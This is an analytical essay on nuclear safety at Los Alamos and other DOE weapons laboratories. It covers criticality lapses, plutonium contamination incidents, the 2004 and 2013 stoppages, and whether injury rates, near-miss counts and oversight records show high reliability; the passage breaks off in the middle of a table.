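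NNSA (2005) rated the laboratory's operations unsatisfactory for fiscal 2004 and paid the university $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee. It called this the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory, but the $5.8 million withheld was less than 5 percent of the lower estimate of the stand-down's cost. The penalty may have hurt the university's reputation more than its finances, because DOE had already decided to open the contract to bids.

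### The argument over the safety record

Many of the laboratory's scientists thought Nanos had overreacted. Their best-known spokesman was Brad Lee Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked there for 32 years. During the stand-down, he and a colleague compared injury records, and he told Physics Today that Los Alamos had led comparable DOE laboratories on safety since 2000. He said a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but stopping for two months made no sense. In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (2004), he also objected that Nanos had shut everything down when the preliminary investigations had just begun.

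Lee McAtee, who led the laboratory's health and safety division, replied that the record was not good enough. He reported 2.5 recordable injuries per 100 full-time employees at Los Alamos, against a DOE average of 1.8 at the end of 2003. The rates at two science laboratories, Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley, were 1.5 and 1.2. According to ISHN's *Los Alamos safety record* (2005), he added that the Los Alamos figure included subcontractors, who tend to do more dangerous jobs, and that the laboratory was probably slightly better than average after adjusting for this. He still thought that was too low a standard for a laboratory whose hazards could be catastrophic.

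The two men's claims conflict less than their tone suggests. McAtee's figures show that the injury rate at Los Alamos fell from 6.0 in 1996 to 1.5 in 2001 and then rose, so the laboratory could have led its peers in safety early in Holian's period and lost that lead later. The choice of peers also matters, because a laboratory that makes weapon parts may not be comparable with Brookhaven or Berkeley.

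A more serious difficulty is that injury rates are a poor measure of the hazards that make Los Alamos unusual. They include a sprained ankle but not a container with too much plutonium in it, if nobody is hurt. McAtee himself pointed to serious injuries and near misses since the start of 2003, including four events that could have killed someone. Brookhaven had a lower injury rate but still had a similar laser accident. In September 2003 an unsupervised graduate student there burned both retinas while working without eye protection, according to *SOR 2005-01* (2005), a DOE report.

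Holian had a stronger case about the way Nanos handled the stand-down. In a letter published in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005), he called the decision a "top-down fiat" and argued that safety improves when managers listen to workers and win their support. The laser investigation partly supports him, because Tarantino and colleagues recommended ways for staff to report unsafe acts without fear of punishment. The co-worker who saw the danger might have used one. Staff who expect anger and dismissals have a reason to hide mistakes, but Nanos complained of a "cowboy culture". Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* described how many of them lost trust in him.

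But there is reason to doubt the critics' confidence in the existing culture. Los Alamos officials told GAO that staff knew the rules but had long regarded many precautions as cumbersome and unnecessary. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management found employees complaining that excessive safety, security and environmental requirements obstructed their science. The stand-down did not quickly change these habits. In March 2005 several employees breathed contaminated air after taking off their protective equipment too soon. In June two more inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them went to the hospital but did not tell managers for seven weeks.

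### What a stop of ten months shows

The length of the stand-down is evidence of both concern for safety and a failure of routine hazard control. Nanos was willing to halt most of a laboratory that cost about $2 billion a year to run, and NNSA supported him. An organization with good routine control can usually stop one room or one building, because its managers know that the others are safe. Nanos said he had little confidence that the laboratory had identified its risks. The 430 urgent concerns suggest he was right to doubt it, and many of them must have existed during normal work.

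The wages alone from a similar stop would probably not have ruined a large company with rivals. Even NNSA's upper bound on the cost was less than a fifth of the laboratory's annual operating costs. The greater danger for such a company would have been losing customers, and Los Alamos was clearly better protected from that because it was insulated from competition. Other laboratories and a contractor took over a few tasks, but most customers had to wait. Sandia, which depended on Los Alamos for a component of its neutron generators, which are parts of every nuclear weapon, used up a 60-day stock and then built mock generators to keep its staff in practice. NASA accepted 23 new plutonium heaters for a space probe instead of the 36 it expected, and made up the number with leftovers from an earlier mission.

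Congress could have punished Los Alamos in ways a market could not. At a House hearing in May 2005, Representative Bart Stupak suggested closing the laboratory. Its supporters replied that closure would be impractical and enormously expensive. The laboratory's lack of substitutes therefore protected it from punishment by the government, its owner, as well as from competition.

A company under competitive pressure would probably have chosen a shorter or narrower stop, perhaps like the ones NNSA's local manager had discussed before July. That might have cost far less and kept the staff's cooperation, but it might also have left hundreds of hazards in place. Freedom from competition helped Los Alamos pay for a long and thorough review once its director chose one, but it had not led the laboratory to do that work earlier. Managers in the laser group had taken scientific prizes as evidence of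 safe work, without any pressure from competitors.

The lack of rivals also did not remove the pressure to catch up. The staff who ran weapons simulations worked regular overtime, and several programs gave up the spare time in their schedules. To meet a 2007 deadline for the W88 warhead, Los Alamos planned to make twelve months' worth of plutonium pits in ten months. That work was to take place in the plutonium facility, PF-4, where the laboratory had not finished correcting the causes of the August 2003 contamination when the stand-down began.

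## Criticality and plutonium-handling failures at Los Alamos

The plutonium in PF-4 can harm workers in two main ways. They can inhale it or get it into a wound, so they handle it in gloveboxes. Too much of it in one place can also cause a criticality accident, an unintended self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction whose burst of radiation can kill people nearby. The laboratory's record on these two hazards is better evidence of its reliability than the injury rates its staff argued over after the stand-down.

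### Why plutonium has to stay spread out

When a neutron splits a plutonium nucleus, the nucleus releases about three more neutrons. Each can split another nucleus, escape from the metal, or be absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it. The balance among these outcomes determines the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, sustains itself if *k* is 1, and grows if *k* is above 1.

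Small changes in *k* have large effects when it is close to 1. At 0.96, a single fission leads to an average chain of 1/(1 − 0.96), or 25, fissions. At 0.98, the average is 50. At 1.01, the fission rate would grow about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations, which take far less than a millisecond in a piece of metal.

Mass affects *k* because a neutron in a large piece has to cross more plutonium before it can escape. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the plutonium by eight but the surface by only four. Shape also affects *k*, because a ball has less surface than a rod or sheet of the same mass and so loses fewer neutrons. Neutrons that escape from one piece can also enter its neighbor, so two pieces that are safe separately may be unsafe side by side.

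Water raises *k* by reflecting escaping neutrons back into the plutonium and by slowing them down, which makes them more likely to split a nucleus. Hands have the same effect because they contain so much water. Reaching into a glovebox to separate two pieces of plutonium can therefore raise *k*. In *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), an investigation by the nonprofit news organization Center for Public Integrity, former NNSA safety chief Don Nichols said that everyone should back away while engineers work out a safe approach.

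Three people have died in criticality accidents at Los Alamos. In 1945 Harry Daghlian was surrounding a piece of plutonium with tungsten bricks, which reflected neutrons back into it, when he dropped the last brick. The next year Louis Slotin was lowering half of a beryllium shell, another reflector, over a plutonium core when the shell slipped off his screwdriver. Cecil Kelley died in 1958 after stirring a vat in which plutonium had become too concentrated. In 2000 the laboratory and Russian specialists published a review of 60 criticality accidents and concluded that the human element was the main cause of every one.

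DOE requires an evaluation of every operation with fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. Analysts calculate *k* for normal work and for credible mishaps, such as a leak of cooling water or an earthquake, and choose controls that keep it below 1 in every case. These include rules, such as a maximum mass for each storage location, and physical controls, such as a bar that keeps containers apart. The laboratory lists the controls in an approval document and posts a sign at the glovebox. Under industry standards, the sign only supplements the written work procedure, according to a Safety Board staff review that the board's chairman, Winokur (2013), sent to the energy secretary.

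### Eight rods and a photograph

On August 4, 2011, workers at PF-4 cast plutonium rods and stored them in a glovebox. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011), the rods were in canisters, with four rods in each of two storage locations. Tape and a loose iron bar marked the boundary between the two locations.

A photographer arrived on the afternoon of August 11. The project's lead engineer, who had permission to use the glovebox, had planned to hold up each rod herself, but she was on a late lunch break. A colleague from another group started without her, although he did not have permission to work in that glovebox. He saw the posted limits but did not read them, and he then broke three controls.

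| Control | Purpose | What the worker did |
|---|---|---|
| Rods stay in their canisters | Reduces the exchange of neutrons between rods | Took them out and put them on the glovebox floor |
| Mass limit for each location | Keeps too much plutonium from collecting in one place | Put all eight rods in one location |
| Bar between the two locations | Keeps the two groups physically apart | Used the bar to prop up rods |

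The lead engineer came in at about 2:15 and suspected a problem that nobody else in the room had noticed. The laboratory's rules required workers to stop, leave the material alone, stay at least 15 feet away, warn others and wait for instructions. Instead, she suggested that her colleague put the rods back, and he did. The photographer, who had his pictures, left. Her supervisor said that a casting operation elsewhere in the room should continue. Some people in the room did not learn about the problem for 20 to 30 minutes, and one technician was sitting near the glovebox the whole time.

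The criticality specialists heard about the incident at about 2:35. Their field staff walked ten minutes to a parking garage, searched its three floors for their car, and drove five miles to PF-4, where they arrived at about 3:15. They found no remaining hazard, and no chain reaction had started.

It is hard to tell how close the rods came to a criticality accident. The Center said the arrangement nearly caused a runaway reaction and that the worker exceeded the posted limit by about 25 percent. But a posted limit includes a safety margin, so exceeding it by 25 percent does not mean exceeding the amount that would sustain a chain reaction by 25 percent. Neither the Center nor the laboratory gave a value of *k* for the eight rods. Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's leading criticality safety expert, said, more cautiously, that the workers were lucky because they could have brought in more material.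 The controls that should have stopped them had already failed, and the remaining protection was the margin built into the limits and the small number of rods.

The Center presented the photographs as an attempt to impress managers. The laboratory's investigators said photography was a common task for the group, and the worker had booked the photographer in advance. Bowen also accused senior managers of delaying the call to safety experts because they feared publicity, and he recalled hearing about the error about 90 minutes after it was discovered. According to the laboratory's timeline, his group heard much sooner, though Bowen himself may have learned later than his staff. The walk to the garage explains some of the delay, and that part involved no attempt to hide the event.

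The investigators found no time pressure on the job, since the rods were due to stay in the glovebox for at least another month. They blamed weak training and informal authorization. Each group certified its own plutonium handlers, and the quarterly check of a handler's skills could consist of watching one material movement. The worker usually handled very small quantities in gloveboxes that each counted as one location. He had never seen a dividing bar, and he had seen the same plutonium in one place during casting. In March, managers had assigned each glovebox an owner who was supposed to know what work was done in it, but there was no written procedure for getting the owner's permission.

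Neither competition nor a deadline played a part in the best-documented criticality lapse at Los Alamos. A worker at a competitive firm could have made the same mistake, and freedom from competition had not led the laboratory to provide the training or paperwork that would have prevented it.

### The pause of June 2013

Most of the laboratory's criticality specialists then left. Bowen told the Center that 12 of 14 left within about a year and a half. He blamed managers, including an official from one of the operating companies. He said the official repeatedly told him the laboratory did not need a criticality safety program. The official did not respond to the Center's requests for comment. A group of DOE experts reported in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management."

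The laboratory's criticality safety program was already deficient when a for-profit contractor took over in 2006. In 2005, when the University of California still ran the laboratory, NNSA found that the program depended on the knowledge of a few experts and did not meet DOE requirements. The new contractor promised to fix these problems but repeatedly missed its deadlines. In 2007 it discovered that the approved loading of some storage rooms could have produced a critical arrangement. NNSA oversaw both operators, and Winokur partly blamed federal oversight in his letter.

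When the board's staff visited in May 2013, they found that 135 of the laboratory's 513 operations with fissile material had no criticality safety evaluation, and 110 of these were in PF-4. Most of the controls were missing from the written procedures, and operators usually worked from the signs instead. Container labels typically omitted the mass of plutonium inside. The contractor had decided it needed 17 criticality analysts but had two full-time and two part-time, with help from three part-time subcontractors.

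The margins in the calculations were also thin. Los Alamos accepted any calculated *k* up to 0.98. The remaining 0.02 had to cover both errors in the computer model and a deliberate safety margin. The allowance for model error ranged from 0.0099 to 0.0186, which left a deliberate margin of 0.0014 to 0.0101. Livermore and the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, which have the same public owner as Los Alamos, usually kept a deliberate margin of 0.02. To match them, Los Alamos would have had to lower its ceiling to between 0.961 and 0.970. Eight of the 12 evaluations that the staff read included a credible mishap with *k* above 0.96, so many of these cases would have failed the stricter test. This doesn't mean that PF-4 was about to have an accident, because the mishaps would have had to happen first.

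The staff also counted 16 infractions (breaches of the criticality limits) in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013. If infractions were independent and their underlying rate had stayed the same, 15 or more of the 46 would fall in the final six months only about one time in thirty, so the rate of detected infractions probably did rise. Closer inspection could explain some of the rise, since federal overseers found six of the 15 infractions in 2013. The staff thought the effect of the retraining that followed the 2011 incident might be wearing off.

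They found one infraction themselves, a container in part of a glovebox where no fissile material was allowed. This time the laboratory's personnel evacuated the room and called the specialists. But at a meeting the next day, several plutonium handlers and production managers argued that it should not count as an infraction, because the glovebox contained no liquid at the time.

PF-4 stopped its program work on June 27, 2013. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) reports that NNSA's acting head, Neile Miller, made the first move. After four federal experts told her that Los Alamos lacked the people to prevent a criticality accident, she telephoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and recommended an immediate shutdown. By her account, he was reluctant because he thought he could fix the problems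 while work continued, but he agreed and gave the order within a day. In 2004, by contrast, a Los Alamos director had stopped the laboratory's work on his own initiative.

Schneider (2014) reported in *Review Finds Widespread Criticality Safety Issues* that the laboratory's own analysis of the infractions identified five root causes and 22 contributing causes. Managers reacted to events instead of following a plan. Investigations did not identify the management failings behind the infractions, and the resulting corrective actions were vague and short-sighted. This helps explain why the laboratory completed its list of fixes after the incident with the rods yet had nearly twice the rate of infractions two years later.

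### How long PF-4 stayed closed

McMillan told staff to expect a pause of less than a year. The Center found that parts of PF-4 stayed closed for nearly four years, during which NNSA missed 29 planned tests of pits from existing warheads. In 2013, the laboratory estimated internally that lost productivity cost as much as $1.36 million a day.

NNSA's administrator, Frank Klotz, objected that the Center's first article had attacked the laboratory's safety culture without all the facts or the full context. His statement, reprinted in the Los Alamos Daily Post as *Klotz Responds To Center For Public Integrity's Series On Safety Culture*, said that NNSA had withheld more than $82 million in fees from 2013 through 2016 because of safety and operational problems. This matters because the Center had emphasized NNSA's decision to drop a proposed fine of just over half a million dollars. Klotz also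 pointed out that no DOE nuclear facility had had a criticality accident in nearly 40 years. That record is good evidence about outcomes, but it doesn't show how much safety margin remained at PF-4.

His claim that PF-4 had resumed all of its paused operations by late 2016 is doubtful. *Don't trust what NNSA and LANL say*, a reply by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, quotes a September 2016 report by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that listed 18 remaining readiness activities. In June 2017, the head of NNSA's Los Alamos office told a public hearing that work with plutonium liquids still lacked federal permission. One such process, which uses nitric acid, restarted only in the spring of 2025, according to the Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026).

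A DOE review of criticality risks at 24 nuclear sites, issued in February 2017, found that only Los Alamos failed to meet expectations. The Center reported that Los Alamos had broken the industry's criticality rules three times more often in the previous year than the other 23 sites combined. Those sites also belonged to the government and had no market rivals, so freedom from market competition cannot explain why Los Alamos did so much worse.

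### The waste drum of 2014

The most expensive failure happened far from PF-4, in February 2014, when a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in southeastern New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed nitrate salts, a residue of plutonium processing, with wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent. The nitrates reacted with the organic material in the litter, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed.

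The drum released radioactive material into the repository, which closed for more than two years. Ventilation filters caught most of the material that became airborne. The Center for Public Integrity put the cost to the government at more than a billion dollars, several times NNSA's upper estimate for the 2004 stand-down. ExchangeMonitor reported that Los Alamos was treating dozens of other containers of potentially explosive nitrate-salt waste in 2017.

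The laboratory had reason to know about this kind of reaction. DOE had barred cheesecloth, another organic material, from plutonium cleanups since 1994 because it can easily react with plutonium and catch fire. In August 2003 two PF-4 workers inhaled plutonium after cheesecloth reacted with plutonium and acid. In June 2016, more than two years after the drum burst, workers spilled about seven tablespoons of plutonium solution in a glovebox, wiped it up with cheesecloth and threw the cloth into bins with other nuclear materials.

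### PF-4 in 2025 and 2026

The Safety Board keeps resident inspectors at Los Alamos who report every week on minor problems as well as serious ones, so a long list of incidents partly reflects close observation. PF-4 also has about 400 gloveboxes, and some leak every year. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the laboratory counted nearly three leaks a month in a 2013 study. If the number of gloveboxes has stayed about the same, that is one leak per glovebox every 11 or 12 years.

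In the summer of 2025, a worker suffered a contaminated puncture wound. The contractor's investigators traced it to two root causes and five contributing factors, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 22, 2025* (2025). That November, workers replaced a glovebox window, a job that required opening the glovebox, so it no longer served as a barrier. Plutonium contaminated the skin of two workers, and a nasal smear from a third tested positive, the Santa Fe New Mexican's *Workers contaminated at Los Alamos National Laboratory as glovebox window removed* (2025) reported.

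In or before early December 2025, a sealed container of heat-source plutonium, a highly radioactive form that powers space probes, suddenly lost pressure while workers were cutting it open in a glovebox. In February, workers removing an old cutting tool found fragments that the release had forced underneath it. They stopped work, reported the discovery, and then put the fragments into a strong container. At least this material had stayed inside the glovebox. The laboratory stopped accepting containers of that type until it could prevent another release, and in March NNSA approved a revised safety basis for handling them.

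Also in February, a minimal amount of contamination reached a worker through a small hole in a glovebox glove. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 13, 2026* (2026) records that the worker missed the contamination when checking for radiation at the glovebox, and that a second check at the facility's exit detected it.

In April 2026 a bag of low-level waste, mostly cut piping, broke open in a PF-4 corridor. It left a trail of brown, sticky material and contaminated several workers' protective clothing, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). Workers had triple-bagged the waste and found no contamination on the outside before moving it, but all three layers failed, leaving protective clothing as the remaining barrier.

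The violation in May involved a more important barrier. On May 8 workers fitted a metal plate into a ventilation duct that forms part of PF-4's confinement boundary, the walls, ducts and filters that keep plutonium inside the building. They did not tell the operations center, so its staff did not take the precautions that the safety rules require for changes to the boundary. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported that the staff discovered the omission the next day and declared a violation. Engineers confirmed that the plate was sound, so the physical boundary had remained intact.

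An unnoticed gap in the boundary would be most dangerous during a fire or an earthquake. DOE has estimated that a release of about one kilogram of plutonium from PF-4 would eventually cause nine cancer deaths on average. A study led by Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, put the worst-case toll at about 1,000, according to KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026). DOE and Philippe both consider the chance of such a release very small, but PF-4 now operates around the clock as the government seeks more pits.

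On June 15, 2026, a fire broke out in a PF-4 glovebox. Workers had put resin that had not yet absorbed any nuclear material into a furnace and left the room, as their permit allowed. When they returned, they noticed an odd smell, then saw smoke and flames. They turned off the furnace and set off the alarm, which also closed dampers in the line of gloveboxes, and everyone left. The resin burned itself out. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported no injuries and no spread of contamination. Engineers judged that the glovebox could still confine the plutonium residue left from earlier work, although heat might have weakened the gloves.

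The furnace was programmed to a temperature that should have been well below the resin's ignition point. *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that no explanation had appeared by July 30. The Safety Board had lost its vice chair in October 2025. By July 30 it was pausing publication of its weekly reports, and the latest available for Los Alamos covered the week ending June 26.

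### Which failures recur

A failure recurs when the same control fails again after the laboratory has had a chance to correct it. Two fires or two leaks do not necessarily meet that definition. With hundreds of gloveboxes in use, some gloves will tear and some gaskets will wear out. In November 2024, plastic from a faulty light bulb melted, dripped onto glovebox parts and started a fire, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Small fire from faulty LED light bulb self-extinguished at LANL plutonium facility* (2024). That fire happened in the same building as the resin fire, but the two had little else in common. The container that lost pressure is, so far, a single case.

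The waste bags meet that test. After a similar spill in May 2025, the contractor required heavy or sharp waste to be triple-bagged or put in extra-thick bags. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 8, 2025* (2025) says that around the end of July, six workers got contamination on their shoe covers near damaged waste bags in the basement, and their monitors alarmed as they tried to leave. The bag that broke in April 2026 complied with the new rule, so the laboratory had learned from the earlier spill but chosen too weak a remedy.

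The missed notification in May 2026 was the third of its kind in about five years. In 2021 staff measured the flow in the ventilation system without taking the required precautions, and in 2025 a construction project drilled through the facility's wall without them. None of the three incidents is known to have released plutonium. But the precautions are meant to protect against unsound alterations, and they depend on someone telling the operations center.

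Most PF-4 gloveboxes have no automatic fire suppression, although DOE standards call for it. Since about 2017 the laboratory has relied instead on detailed evaluations of the fire hazards in each glovebox. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board counted four preventable glovebox fires between January 2023 and June 2026 in work that had not received an adequate evaluation. The fires had different sources of heat, and besides the resin fire they involved a disk of grit paper, the grinding of old material and a saw blade. In three of the four, including the resin fire, someone had changed the work and nobody had evaluated the new hazard.

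Los Alamos also keeps finding nuclear material in the wrong place or without proper records. Twice in 2015, workers found tubes of plutonium solution in little-used rooms, with labels that made it hard to tell how much they held. In June 2026, a routine check of the inventory database led staff to a small amount of nuclear material that had been in non-standard containers outside the gloveboxes for several years. The amount was within the safety basis limits.

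Many of these failures, including those involving the rods and the resin, began when someone changed a job or did something that the hazard analysis had not covered. The analysts in 2011 had never considered taking the rods out for a photograph. The work document for the ventilation duct did not identify the job as affecting a safety system. An organization can evaluate its regular work thoroughly and still have such failures if its staff do not recognize when a job has become a different one.

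Responses to trouble seem to have improved more than the planning of work. In 2011 the worker put the plutonium back by hand, at the lead engineer's suggestion, while others in the room kept working. The workers who found the fragments in February 2026 stopped and called for help, and those who discovered the fire in June raised the alarm and left in an orderly way. But the resin test had gone ahead without a proper fire evaluation, just as the photography had without a criticality evaluation 15 years earlier.

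## Whether the laboratories meet the standard of high reliability

Whether the national laboratories count as high-reliability organizations depends on the measure used. They have gone decades without a catastrophe, and DOE's injury rates are low. But serious near misses keep happening, and a 2004 Safety Board study found that DOE fully met few of the recommendations from reliability research. Each of these measures can also make a dangerous site look safe or a careful one look dangerous.

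### Decades without a catastrophe

The laboratories look most reliable when judged by their lack of disasters. In 2004 Matthews and colleagues wrote that the defense nuclear programs had suffered nothing on the scale of *Challenger* or Three Mile Island since 1969, when a fire at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, released radioactive material. The Los Alamos waste drum that burst in 2014 exposed 21 people to radiation, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture* (2017), but it killed nobody.

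The absence of a catastrophe since 1969 is only limited evidence of high reliability, because even a badly run complex would rarely have one. If catastrophes happened once every 50 years on average, the complex would still have an even chance of having none in the 35 years from 1969 to 2004, and about one chance in three of having none by 2026. The record therefore can't rule out a rate of two catastrophes a century, which would be alarming for plutonium work.

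The record also includes close calls. In *Nuclear Safety*, Matthews (2005) described a fire at Rocky Flats that burned nearly 350 kilograms of plutonium and exposed 41 workers. Little contamination left the site, but the fire was out of control in a building that held more than a ton of plutonium. Matthews thought it could have caused a catastrophic release or a criticality accident.

Roberts's rough test, which counts avoided catastrophes, is hard to apply here. In 2013 Los Alamos had 513 operations with fissile material. If staff had carried out each just once a week, they would have had more than 26,000 chances a year to make a mistake. If each chance counted as an avoided catastrophe, the laboratory could have qualified within a year, but most single mistakes could not have started a chain reaction, because the limits include a margin. It would make more sense to count only the occasions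 when one more error would have caused a disaster, but that number would be much smaller and very hard to establish.

### What injury rates measure

Injuries are common enough to give meaningful rates. The usual measure is the number of recordable cases, which need medical treatment beyond first aid, per 100 full-time workers. From 1990 to 2002, DOE's rates of recordable and lost-workday cases were about half the national industrial average, according to Matthews and colleagues, but commercial nuclear plants had even lower rates.

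DOE still does well by this measure. The table compares fiscal 2025 figures for DOE and its contractors, from the department's *CAIRS Fiscal Years 2021-2025 In Review* (2025), with calendar 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026).

| Group | Recordable cases per 100 full-time workers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| DOE and its contractors | 0.75 |
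| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.7 |
| Utilities | 1.7 |
| Construction | 2.0 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 |
| All private industry | 2.3 |

DOE's rate is about a third of the private-sector average, but that average includes warehouses and nursing homes, where injuries are common. A company with four scientists for every construction worker would have a rate of about 1.0 if each group matched its national average. By that rough comparison, DOE's rate is somewhat lower than its mix of work would predict. The Bureau's figures cover utilities as a whole, so they don't show whether nuclear plants still have a lower rate than DOE.

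DOE's recent improvement is mostly due to the decline in COVID-19 cases. Its rate of recorded cases per 100 workers fell from 1.23 in fiscal 2022 to 0.75 in fiscal 2025, while recorded COVID-19 cases fell from 654 to 8. Excluding COVID-19, the number of cases rose slightly, from 1,146 to 1,175, and the rate barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75.

Earlier trends are no more trustworthy. Matthews pointed out that DOE's lost-workday rates before 1990 were nearly 50 percent lower than those of the early 1990s, so the later decline could be an artifact of how lost workdays were counted. In 2017 NNSA gave the Center for Public Integrity a chart on which lost workdays at its sites held fairly steady and were lower than in comparable industries. But the chart used the 2015 industry rate for every year, which hid a steady improvement in private industry. NNSA said it had done this to make the chart readable.

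The records may also be inaccurate. Matthews and colleagues called DOE's injury reporting suspect in 2004, and the Department of Energy (2025) included an appendix on misclassified cases in its review of injury recordkeeping.

Even perfect injury records would be of little help in estimating the risk of a nuclear disaster. Overexertion and similar strains, contact with objects, and falls accounted for 88 percent of DOE's cases in fiscal 2025. Matthews reported that radiation caused only four of the 453 accidental deaths in the defense nuclear complex over 61 years. Transport, construction and ordinary industrial accidents caused most of the others.

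The two kinds of risk can diverge widely, as they did at Los Alamos. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Injuries Continue Decline* carried the laboratory's announcement that recordable cases fell 21 percent in 2025. That same year, workers at PF-4 suffered a contaminated puncture wound and two other contamination incidents. The divergence was more extreme at NASA, which compared well with DOE on lost workdays and whose safety figures showed no sign of trouble before either shuttle disaster.

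Low injury rates can increase the risk of a disaster if managers respond to them by relaxing controls. At the Safety Board's hearings in 2003, when the department was planning to reduce its own oversight and rely more on contractors, senior DOE officials cited falling injury rates as evidence that their safety system was working. Matthews and colleagues considered this false logic. They also described what the organizational researcher Scott Snook calls practical drift. Safety rules are written for the worst case, but most days are routine, so workers adopt easier methods that seem adequate. These work until conditions become abnormal and the original rules are needed.

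### Near misses at the weapons laboratories

Near misses come closer to measuring the risk of disaster. GAO's *Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2007) counted nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses, none of them fatal, at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia since 2000. The count included every accident that met DOE's threshold for a formal federal investigation, such as a hospital stay of five days or damage of $1 million, and the most serious events that the contractors had investigated themselves.

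The total number of events can't show how close the laboratories came to a catastrophe, because it gives a fall from a ladder the same weight as an inhalation of plutonium. In 2003 a temporary hoisting beam fell at a Sandia construction site and crushed an ironworker's foot. In 2006 an electrician at Livermore missed a step on a ladder and spent nearly a month in the hospital. Either accident could have happened at an ordinary company. But in 2000 a plutonium leak from a Los Alamos glovebox system caused one of the ten worst radioactive intakes in 41 years of records.

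GAO reviewed nearly 100 reports on safety at the three laboratories and found that they repeatedly cited lax attitudes toward procedures, poor correction of known problems and weak federal oversight as causes. Several investigators concluded that staff could have prevented an accident by applying the lessons of an earlier one. Such failures are a serious shortcoming because learning from errors is central to the theory of high reliability.

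GAO stressed that 15 of the accidents had happened after the stand-down at Los Alamos and a similar stoppage at Livermore. But the same figures suggest some improvement, from about nine serious events a year between 2000 and 2004 to five or six a year from the start of 2005. Some of that decline could be due to hazardous work being suspended in 2005 and early 2006.

On January 15, 2005, Livermore's director suspended all program work in the laboratory's plutonium facility. Many safety problems there had gone unresolved, and the previous year federal reviewers had questioned whether the fire-suppression and ventilation systems would be adequate in an accident. The facility did not return to full operation for 16 months. Livermore had the same owner as Los Alamos and, at the time, was run by the same university, so it is not an independent test of public ownership. But the stoppage does show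 that more than one site had serious weaknesses in plutonium safety.

Sandia, which a company operated, had its own near-disaster in August 2011. Researchers were melting lithium, a metal that reacts violently with water, to study its possible use in an advanced reactor. Someone turned the wrong valve, a heater cracked, and molten lithium sprayed onto a coolant pipe. The explosion lifted the building's roof, knocked one worker to the floor and threw debris that narrowly missed another.

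The experiment was due to end three days later, on a schedule that no competitor had set. DOE's investigators found that the work was "sufficiently behind schedule so as to encourage short cuts."

More accidents followed at Sandia. In 2012 a battery caught fire, nobody in the test area called for emergency help, and the firefighters who eventually came used the wrong type of extinguisher. In 2013 a detonator went off in a worker's hand, minutes after he had removed it from a block of explosive. Klotz, then NNSA's administrator, wrote in 2015 that Sandia's earlier corrective actions had not prevented similar events. At Livermore, also in 2013, sulfuric acid sprayed three workers making explosives and severely burned two of them.

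The Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) counted 288 near misses across the whole department in those four years, among 4,027 reports of all kinds. That is about one near miss for every 2,100 worker-years, based on the hours in the department's injury data. The yearly number stayed between 67 and 78, with no strong trend.

The department also received 24 reports about criticality controls over the four years. That seems low compared with the 46 breaches of criticality limits that Safety Board staff counted at Los Alamos alone between 2011 and mid-2013. Practice may have improved, but the counts probably also have different thresholds, because DOE lets sites record their least serious events only locally.

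### Why closely watched sites look worse

The number of lapses on record depends on how many occur and how many are found and reported. Suppose one site has 100 lapses a year and its inspectors find 10 percent of them, while another has 40 and its inspectors find 75 percent. The first site would have 10 lapses on record and the second would have 30. The second site would look less safe, even though it had fewer than half as many lapses.

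Closer inspection alone could make a public laboratory look worse than a private plant with the same number of lapses. By 2007, the Safety Board had full-time representatives at both Livermore and Los Alamos, but few companies have an outside inspector who publicly reports problems such as a torn glove.

DOE warns that differences in the number of reports do not indicate performance, because sites vary in their hazards, pace of work and reporting practices. The department received 1,104 reports in fiscal 2023, up from 947 the year before, but part of the increase came from one site that repeatedly reported faults in a fire protection system. The rise is therefore weak evidence about safety at the other sites.

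Penalty counts are also an imperfect measure of safety, because they depend partly on how actively DOE enforces its rules and how long cases take. DOE's notice for the Sandia explosion, for example, came more than three years after the event. The Center for Public Integrity reported that DOE sent contractors at seven weapons sites 16 violation notices, letters and consent orders in fiscal 2015, up from five in 2013. The Center took this as a sign that serious accidents had become more frequent. James McConnell, NNSA's top safety official, did not dispute the rise but suggested that any spike in accidents might have happened a year or two earlier.

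The bias is smallest for failures that nobody could overlook. People would have noticed a lifted roof at Sandia or a contaminated waste repository however many inspectors were present, but missing labels and small breaches of mass limits come to light mainly because somebody looks for them. Conspicuous failures are therefore more reliable evidence for comparing laboratories with companies, although there are too few of them to give precise rates.

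### How the Safety Board graded the department

An assessor can judge reliability by counting events or by asking whether an organization has the attributes that are supposed to prevent accidents. Matthews and colleagues listed 68 such attributes, based on reliability research, testimony at public hearings and the experience of the Safety Board and its staff. The board compared the list with DOE's testimony and written directives, then judged how well DOE met each attribute in practice.

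| Area | Substantially met | Partially met | Needs improvement |
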